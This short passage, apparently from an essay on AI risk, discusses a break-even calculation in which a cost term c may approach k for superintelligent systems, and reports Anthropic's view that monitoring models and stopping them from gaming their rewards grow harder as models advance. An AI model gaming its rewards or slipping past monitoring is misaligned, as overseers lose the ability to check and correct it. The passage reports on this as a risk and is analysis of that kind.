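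In the break-even calculation, c may be well below k for today's models but much closer to it for a superintelligence. The gap would narrow if the methods that separate careful developers from reckless ones stopped working on more capable systems. Anthropic says that monitoring models and stopping them from gaming their rewards both get harder as models advance.
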